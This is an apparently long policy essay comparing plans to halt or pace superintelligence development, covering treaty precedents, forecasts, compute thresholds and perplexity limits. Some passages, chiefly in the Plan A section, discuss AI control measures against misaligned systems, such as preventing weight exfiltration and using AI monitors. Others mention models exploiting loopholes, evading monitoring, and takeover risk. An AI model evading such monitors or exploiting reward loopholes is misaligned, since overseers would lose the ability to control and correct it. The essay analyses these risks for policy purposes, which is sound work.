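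Past nuclear agreements suggest that an agreement of this kind could last for decades but might not. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that START and its successor, New START, limited nuclear weapons for a few decades before New START expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. People who have run war games about AI agreements also report that the agreements often broke down. This is only weak evidence that a real one might not last, because the results of war games depend heavily on what their designers assume.

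Defenders of MIRI's approach reply that the agreement creates a governing body that can revise the rules and approve credible safety cases once researchers produce them. They argue that its members will by then know far more than anyone who tries to write exact conditions today. This is a good answer to the charge that the halt must be permanent. It is less convincing on whether the halt could end suddenly, because the body can't make the United States or China stay in the agreement.

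Scher and colleagues recognise that the halt could end badly. Leaders might come to fear that a secret project would build superintelligence despite the agreement, and consider abandoning it to build their own first. An agreed procedure for small, reversible relaxations might make this less likely, because governments losing patience would have something to wait for besides the end of the entire ban. For example, the Council could raise the training threshold slightly at a three-year review and lower it again if tests went badly.

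### Safety research without frontier models

All these ways of ending the halt depend on progress in safety research, some of which the halt would restrict. At first, researchers would still have plenty to study, because MIRI's agreement would let them keep using existing models. They would have years to fix those models' known faults without a new model changing the problem every few months. Theoretical work, formal proofs and studies of how existing models work internally also don't need larger models.

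Research that involves new ways of training AI would be harder. Under MIRI's list of approved training methods, researchers would need permission to test a new safety method on anything but a small model. One hope in the MAGIC paper is to find AI designs that people could understand. If such a design also led to strong general AI, MIRI's technical body might have to ban research on it, which would block one of the more promising ways to end the halt.

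The international technical body could make exceptions to the halt. In one defender's example, a government safety team that needed more compute for an experiment would apply to the body, independent researchers would check that the need was real, and the body would provide a data centre. This could work for a few large experiments a year, but most AI researchers learn by trying many things quickly.

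Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers can't study those problems safely with or without a halt. Their critics think developers could still contain some models that are stronger than today's. Experiments on such models might reveal problems that weaker ones don't have, and the models could do some of the research themselves.

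If all of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies spent 20 years on safety, they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work. Governments might pay them to switch, as an international centre founded in 1994 did to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research. By Alexander's account, AI systems as good as the best human researchers could do tens of billions of researcher-years, at least 100,000 times as much. Even if most of that work were worthless, the rest could far exceed what the human researchers would produce, provided people could tell the good work from the bad. They could check only a tiny fraction of it themselves, so they would have to trust other AI systems to check the rest.

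Safety research can therefore make real progress during a halt, especially in the early years. Nobody knows whether the remaining problems are visible in today's models, so it is unclear whether that progress would be enough.

### Plan A

The main alternative to a halt would use those stronger models. AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes this alternative in *AI 2040* (July 2026) as a year-by-year scenario called Plan A. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene.

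The scenario starts in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming advances convinces the American president that the race is out of control. The United States can't slow down alone without letting China catch up, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it shares the fear and partly because it is behind and prefers an enforced tie to losing.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both cheat as much as they can. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and other evidence, and move them to monitored data centres called "whitesites". Each country's auditors can inspect the other's sites. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years.

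The AI Futures Project expects the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the chips that remain hidden. That sounds optimistic by MIRI's standards. For every million H100s a country owns, the hidden 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours and one of 10^27 FLOP in about two years. MIRI would ban both runs. Plan A can tolerate the hidden chips only if the AI Futures Project is right that a country would need much longer than that to build something dangerous with them.

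But Plan A has one advantage over a halt here, because its legal AI systems keep improving and a secret project has to beat much stronger rivals. During a long halt, a project of the same size might produce the strongest AI in the world. However, Plan A would make its new systems available to everyone, including people who might use them to help a secret project.

| Period | What happens under Plan A |
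|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China make the deal and move chips to monitored sites |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger AI under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and these AI systems work on alignment |
| Around 2040 | Governments hand some ultimate powers to AI they trust, and superintelligence follows |

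The pause in the mid-2030s is the most important step. The plan relies mainly on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, so developers wouldn't need to prove that their systems were aligned. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards would search everyone who entered or left, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would deliberately create misaligned systems under strict conditions to see what they tried to do. Alexander accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

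Plan A would therefore pause at roughly the level where Miotti thinks the danger begins, and run millions or billions of copies of that AI. The safeguards might work, since the systems would have no legal way to get more compute for a secret project of their own. But governments would have to get the security right from the start, and one badly run site could be enough for them to lose control.

Once people trusted the AI systems, they would give them the final say over a few powers, such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Politicians would still make policy, but an AI could refuse to help with a coup. Some readers will find this more alarming than the AI race it is meant to end. The argument is that agreements collapse because people break them, so an aligned AI that controlled the weapons would remove much of the pressure to hurry. If it reported that a safe superintelligence would take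 until 2100, people could wait that long.

The handover can't be delayed for very long. Alexander argues that the deal might collapse within a few decades, that better chips and methods will eventually make secret AI projects too easy, and that the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, adds up in the meantime. This is a strong argument against a 50-year halt, but it also applies to Plan A. If alignment proved much harder than expected, development would stay paused while the deal grew weaker. One supporter suggests switching to methods of making people more intelligent, but those would probably take decades too. Even the planned schedule is tight, because Alexander describes about ten years of work after the pause in the mid-2030s but dates the handover to around 2040.

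Plan A would still change life very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would pay every citizen a dividend, which Alexander says would rise from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend would give many people a reason to support the plan, but governments would have to manage the loss of most jobs while policing the most demanding arms control agreement in history.

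The bargain with China may be the weakest part of Plan A. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment. Plan A doesn't really answer this, because it assumes that American leaders make good decisions. MIRI's agreement would also cost the United States its lead, but MIRI can at least tell an American president that nobody else will get a stronger AI.

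### Limits that depend on evidence

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a less demanding, conditional treaty in their 2025 review. Developers could continue above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would have auditors examine the models, the security around them and the companies' management, and could order a pause if the auditors found the risk unacceptable.

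This would be much easier to sign than a halt, because governments that disagree about the danger can still agree to look for it. It also moves the judgement from companies to public bodies, which addresses part of Miotti and Wasil's complaint about voluntary policies. But the auditors might order a pause too late if a model hid its abilities or gained them suddenly during training. They would also face great pressure to approve a model that a company had already spent billions of dollars on.

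OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit over time. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

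A moving limit needs a measure. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of this, 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

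The measure takes little computation, developers can follow it during training, and it changes gradually, so negotiators could lower the minimum in small steps. But it doesn't show how a model compares with people at useful work. People don't practise predicting the next word, and a model can be much better at it than a person and still be worse at running a company.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at anything customers care about.

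In the same article, Kaplan warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Scher and colleagues observe that models trained to reason at length, usually by this method, are especially prone to exploiting loopholes. A perplexity limit might therefore encourage training that causes some of the problems the limit is meant to contain.

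These objections seem right if perplexity is the only measure, but it could still be useful alongside tests of real work and dangerous abilities. Phase 0 similarly combines a compute threshold with its remote-worker test. Plan A needs a good measure just as much, because two rivals can't raise a ceiling together unless they agree on where it is.

### The courses compared

| Course | What permits the next step | Who decides | If safety research fails |
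|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Reliable prediction of what a system can do | Unclear, perhaps the international commission | The halt continues |
| MIRI's agreement | Years of success in alignment and agreement among experts | The United States and China, by consensus | The halt continues unless a major member leaves |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A safety case for each system, and a global decision on AGI | Regulators, then a global process | Caps and strict liability remain |
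| Plan A | Confidence that people can control the next level | The United States and China, together | Development stays paused, at the latest near top human level |
| Conditional treaty | Audits that find the risk acceptable | National safety institutes | Auditors order a pause |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Adequate safeguards for the next limit | The laboratories that agree | Laboratories stay below the limit |

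The plans differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under MIRI's agreement, the halt stays in place. Under the conditional treaty, development continues unless the auditors are worried enough to stop it. Plan A allows steady progress until the mid-2030s, then requires strong evidence before going further. A government that thinks today's methods could control an AI as good as the best human experts has good reason to prefer Plan A, because that plan would get far more safety research done. If the government doubts that those methods would work, it should stop development earlier.

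But the courses share several political assumptions. None can work for long unless the leading developers in both the United States and China take part, and Altman and Brockman's proposal would need Chinese laboratories to join an agreement proposed by an American company. Each also needs someone who can refuse permission for years while companies, armies and voters want the benefits. Long agreements also have to survive changes of government. A 20-year halt that began in 2027 would span five American presidential elections.

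MIRI's agreement and Plan A also begin with much of the same work. Both require governments to find the chips, move them to monitored sites and let a rival's inspectors in. Governments could therefore start this work before deciding whether to halt development or continue it under a ceiling. They would have to decide before the monitored sites opened, because the companies that owned the chips would want to know whether they could use them for training.

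## Whether the timetables are realistic

A halt has to start before anyone builds superintelligence and last until researchers know how to build it safely. Whether that is possible depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive, how long governments take to pass laws and agree on treaties, and how long the limits keep working afterwards. In 2024, ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years and wanted a halt of at least twenty years.

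### What the twenty years are for

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because working to it requires checking whether the plan's rules are enough when taken together. He compared the exercise to solving a proof.

Miotti chose 20 years to allow for slow governments, new sciences and projects that overrun. A few people Miotti knew thought this was too short, and Miotti believed that most people who know how long it takes to build institutions would tend to agree.

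The 20-year figure is a requirement that the rules have to meet. Miotti didn't derive it from an estimate of how hard alignment is or a calculation of how long compute limits keep working. But the summary of *A Narrow Path* also predicts that the Phase 0 measures, if carried out correctly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. That prediction can be checked in the way Miotti recommends.

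### How soon superintelligence might arrive

ControlAI based the lower end of its range partly on a blog post by Sam Altman, which Miotti read as predicting superintelligence in three years or a little more. The upper end covers the case where bigger training runs stop helping much but better algorithms keep helping. Counted from October 2024, the range runs from October 2027 to October 2039, so the lower end is now ten months away.

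Several well-known forecasts from November 2026 are close to that early end. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence had seemed most of a decade away earlier in the year. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate Patel hosted between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed mostly about the chance of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

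Paul Christiano invented a standard method for training chatbots, led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, October 2024 | Superintelligence | 2027 to 2039 |
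| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
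| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasts aren't all about the same event. Patel forecasts AI that equals the best experts, which is a little short of superintelligence as the plans define it. The forecasts probably aren't independent either. METR spent three months inside Anthropic, and Patel cites its assessment as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to a METR report. If the same evidence shifted most of these forecasts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

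Some of the measurements are also hard to interpret. OpenAI has published its pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity measure that its chief scientist wants to use for limits. METR estimates that this loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Progress on measures of what the models can do hasn't sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

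There are also plenty of sceptics. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites a September article in which Ramez Naam argued that no intelligence explosion is imminent. Smith doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on this question.

A government has little time whichever side of the argument is right. Erdil, the more sceptical of Patel's two debaters, still gives a 20% chance before 2029. If that risk builds up evenly, about half of it falls in the next twelve months, so a government that wanted to be 90% sure of acting in time would have about a year.

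### How long laws and treaties take

Four earlier agreements give a rough idea of how fast governments move. The table counts calendar years from the first formal proposal, or from the start of formal talks where no single proposal stands out.

| Agreement | Starting point | Opened for signature | In force | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, Irish proposal at the United Nations | 1968 | 1970 | 10 | 12 |
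| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968, British proposal | 1972 | 1975 | 4 | 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968, disarmament talks in Geneva | 1993 | 1997 | 25 | 29 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1983, proposal by Finland, Norway and Sweden | 1987 | 1989 | 4 | 6 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for what MIRI and ControlAI want. It bans a whole class of weapon for every member, covers private industry and sends inspectors into factories. It also took by far the longest to negotiate. But the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for most of the negotiations, and after it accepted them in 1987, negotiators finished in less than six years.

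Like an AI agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors and covers a technology with peaceful uses. But it was easier to negotiate, because the superpowers kept their weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957. Twelve years therefore looks optimistic for an agreement that requires more of the leading powers and needs a new inspectorate, unless something frightens those powers into moving faster.

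The Biological Weapons Convention took seven years, but that is a poor guide to how long an AI treaty would take, because the negotiators left out inspections. The convention is more useful as a precedent for Phase 0. In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaty opened for signature three years later. Critics of a unilateral halt expect other countries to cheat, as the Soviet Union did after signing the treaty.

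The Montreal Protocol was the fastest. It limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Fairly few companies made these chemicals, as is true of advanced chips. The chemical makers could also see substitutes coming, so they expected to stay in business. Narrow AI tools might substitute for some of what AI companies hope to sell, but not for the military and economic lead that governments hope to get from superintelligence.

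When a treaty takes years, it is mostly because someone important doesn't want it. India's prime minister called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a partial ban in less than two weeks, and it took effect that October. The ban left underground tests legal, which let the negotiators avoid the question of inspections. MIRI expects its agreement to take one or two years, which is possible, but only after both governments have decided that they want it.

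Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet proposed a treaty against superintelligence, so the table's count of years from proposal to entry into force hasn't started. If one of them proposed a treaty in January 2027, it would enter into force in 2033 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, in 2039 at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2056 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

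National laws should be quicker, which is the main argument for starting with Phase 0. But since October 2024 neither Congress nor Parliament has enacted a ban on AI that improves AI, a licence requirement for large training runs or a cap on data centres, and the bills to ban superintelligence have not advanced since they were introduced. California came closest with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union began to apply comparable duties in August 2025, under an act it passed before *A Narrow Path* appeared, but neither law stops anyone from training a model.

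Companies can move faster when they want to. In late November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but a company can reverse such a decision as quickly as it made it.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Suppose governments did get a halt into force. Most of the plans would rely on a compute threshold, and a threshold loses strength as training methods improve. A simple formula shows how much:

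effective compute = cap × g^t

The cap is the legal limit in FLOP, g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and t is the number of years since governments chose the cap. Effective compute is how much compute a developer would have needed in the first year to get an equally good model.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, twice the historical rate that MIRI uses. At sixfold, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would do the work of about 2 × 10^26 after three years. Slower progress changes the result enormously:

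| Yearly gain (g) | Doublings of efficiency a year | Effect of the cap after 20 years, multiplied by | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 3,300 | 11 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 7 | 48 |

The 20-year figures for sixfold and threefold gains show only that a fixed threshold can't last 20 years at anything like today's pace of progress. They aren't forecasts, since progress would surely hit some limit first.

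Breakout time shrinks in the same way. In the example, a site with about 100 H100s needs 7.9 years for a forbidden run, assuming that training methods don't improve. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the site would need only about 80 days to train an equally capable model. To restore the 7.9 years, a regulator would have to cut the site to three chips.

The limit also starts to weaken before a treaty takes effect. If negotiators wrote 10^24 FLOP into a draft and the agreement came into force two years later, the limit would be 36 times looser in practice. After the Montreal Protocol's six years, it would be nearly 50,000 times looser. Negotiators should therefore leave the number blank until the end, or write in a formula that lowers it every year.

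Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer who stayed within MIRI's limit could match some of 2026's strongest models by the middle of 2029.

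This has already happened to a real threshold, though a much milder one. When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. By June 2026 it was recommending 10^25. McCandlish said that 10^26 alone could miss some capable models, and that the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident because they relied on that threshold.

In a short forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN thought Anthropic's figures were bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring compute, especially Plan A, which would make new algorithms public on the assumption that all the large clusters would be monitored. Another user inferred that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so its pause couldn't last as long.

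The numbers partly support them. The 15,000 chips in every million that Plan A expects to miss could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks at full theoretical speed, or in a little over six months at 40% utilisation. A secret project of that size could therefore train something like one of 2026's better Claude models within a year, if it had Anthropic's methods.

Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, partly rebutted this. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models, and its strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them. Nobody knows how much compute the first really dangerous model will need, which is what matters for an agreement. If it needs 10^28 FLOP, the limits would last longer, but only by about two and a half years at sixfold gains.

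### How much a research ban would slow progress

The limits fail within a few years at sixfold gains but last for decades at 1.1-fold gains. The plans' timetables therefore depend mostly on how much governments can slow research.

Miotti's 20-year test implies a limit on efficiency gains. If governments want a legal run of 10^24 FLOP to stay below what 10^26 FLOP achieves now, efficiency can rise at most a hundredfold over the 20 years. That is about 1.26-fold a year, or one doubling every three years, so progress would have to slow by about 87% from 2.6 doublings a year. ControlAI would license runs above 10^25 FLOP, which is only a tenth of 10^26, so keeping a run just under its threshold below the same level would require gains of no more than 1.12-fold a year.

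Phase 0 doesn't seem able to do this, because it doesn't restrict human research. MIRI's estimate of the historical rate, threefold a year, comes mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research, so a perfectly enforced Phase 0 might return progress to about that speed. The threshold would then reach the marker in four years. Better hardware would shorten that time, since it lets more people afford the largest legal run.

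MIRI's restrictions on human research target this problem, and Anthropic's evidence gives some reason to think they would work. It suggests that a few laboratories made much of the recent progress, using secret methods that often need a lot of compute to develop.

Reinforcement learning can make models more capable even when pretraining hardly improves. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of OpenAI's gain came from large-scale reinforcement learning, and inspectors who controlled the large clusters could have stopped much of that training.

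A compute cap might also slow research, even without a separate ban on it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times more efficient at 10^25 FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the same pattern in the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. It also suggests that developers took years to correct a mistake in balancing model size and data partly because it mattered little until runs became huge.

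This only partly helps MIRI's case, because a 10^24 FLOP run isn't small. If the benefit in Davidson's example rises steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, a run at MIRI's limit would still be about three times more efficient. The limit would do more to stop researchers from discovering methods that work only at larger scales.

There are also reasons to expect research to continue. Thousands of people know their laboratory's methods, which could spread to less efficient developers for years even without new discoveries. McCandlish expects AI's growing share of algorithmic research to speed up progress even if training runs stay the same size. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. MIRI would also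 leave existing models in use, and people could ask them for better algorithms.

Nobody has tried to ban research of this kind, so any estimate is largely guesswork. Slowing progress from sixfold to threefold seems achievable if laboratories actually stop using AI for research. Slowing it to 1.5-fold might be possible with MIRI's full set of restrictions and willing governments in the United States and China. Holding it to 1.1-fold for 20 years seems much less plausible, because by then a few people working secretly with a small number of chips could undo the effort.

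### Lower thresholds, capability tests and short delays

Defenders of the plans can reply that governments can lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect changes both during negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. The Montreal Protocol is encouraging because its members tightened its limits repeatedly and could do so without ratifying a new treaty each time.

But a lower threshold is useful only if inspectors can enforce it. The 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored can reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, and as methods improve, the same amount of computing will produce increasingly strong models, whatever the official threshold is. Governments would also have to lower the number of chips allowed to go unmonitored, and after a sixteenfold reduction they would be inspecting single chips.

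Cutting the allowance to one chip would make the limits last about a year and a half longer if gains are sixfold a year, and almost seven years longer if they are 1.5-fold. With the marker at 10^26 FLOP, the limits would then last about four years at sixfold gains and 18 years at 1.5-fold. A halt of roughly 20 years is therefore conceivable, but it would need both a severe restriction on research and a register of nearly every advanced chip in the world.

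Capability tests are the other backstop, because a regulator who can measure what a model does has less need to know how much compute went into it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) favours shared measures because laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the laboratories would check the results.

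These measures would catch progress that a compute threshold misses, but they are getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update, describes this difficulty. A test for dangerous research ability needs tasks that today's models fail, and such tasks take longer to write and grade as models improve.

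In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger system, but they share Kaplan's worry that developers could game it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would presumably predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit. But a perplexity limit would respond to some efficiency gains that a compute threshold ignores. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred it to compute for that reason.

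The best reply may be that a halt doesn't have to last 20 years to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that any delay gives society more time to prepare and solve the problems superintelligence would bring. His colleague Thomas Larsen wanted to spread the final stage of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to gain the first year. AI companies would log how they use their chips, sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They would then limit the share of compute used for capabilities work. In the proposal's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to this work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though they aren't confident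 in the details.

They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's. Past treaties make that timetable look very ambitious, but the 1963 test ban suggests it isn't hopeless if both governments are frightened enough. The audits would also give inspectors a head start.

Christiano's condition for ending a pause is less demanding than those in the phased plans. Under his condition, laboratories would stop improving algorithms until they could protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the laboratories couldn't slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Better security is an engineering project that a company could plausibly finish in a few years, but nobody can promise the same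 for alignment.

The value of a short delay depends on what it stops. If laboratories paused large training runs for a year but made their methods six times as efficient in that time, the first run afterwards would match one six times its size from before the pause. Much of the apparent delay would disappear within months. Lorica reports that Anthropic shares this worry about limits on pretraining, since laboratories could spend the time looking for better ways to train. A short halt therefore needs to cover research as well, which makes it harder to negotiate quickly.

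A pause could also come too early. The subtitle of Patel's episode with Erdil and Kokotajlo is a quotation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A government that uses up its political support on a pause in 2027 might not be able to pause again when the models are more dangerous. This worry is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence around 2040, but less so for someone who gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year.

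### Which claims hold up

ControlAI's range of three to fifteen years still looks reasonable. Most of the November forecasts fall inside it, and even Erdil's median for full automation is only slightly later. But two of the three years at the early end have passed without a halt, so the range is less reassuring for governments than it was.

The argument for passing national laws before setting up an international agency is also sound, since each of the four treaties took at least six years to take effect. But Phase 0 will be faster only if legislatures act quickly. A sudden agreement between the United States and China could still come before national laws, as MIRI hopes, and it would do more than any law Britain could pass alone.

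The 20-year halt, as ControlAI published it, fails Miotti's own test. The ban on AI-driven research would still allow human research, which could weaken the compute limits within about four years. After that, the halt would have to depend mostly on the remote-worker test. ControlAI could fix this by adding restrictions like MIRI's on human research, but that would require the intrusive monitoring that *A Narrow Path* tried to avoid.

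A halt of three to five years is a much safer promise. Even rapid progress would take about that long to make the limits useless, provided governments start with low thresholds and keep lowering them. Governments would also have to give safety researchers money, computing power and access to models from the first month, and extend the halt only after showing that research had slowed.
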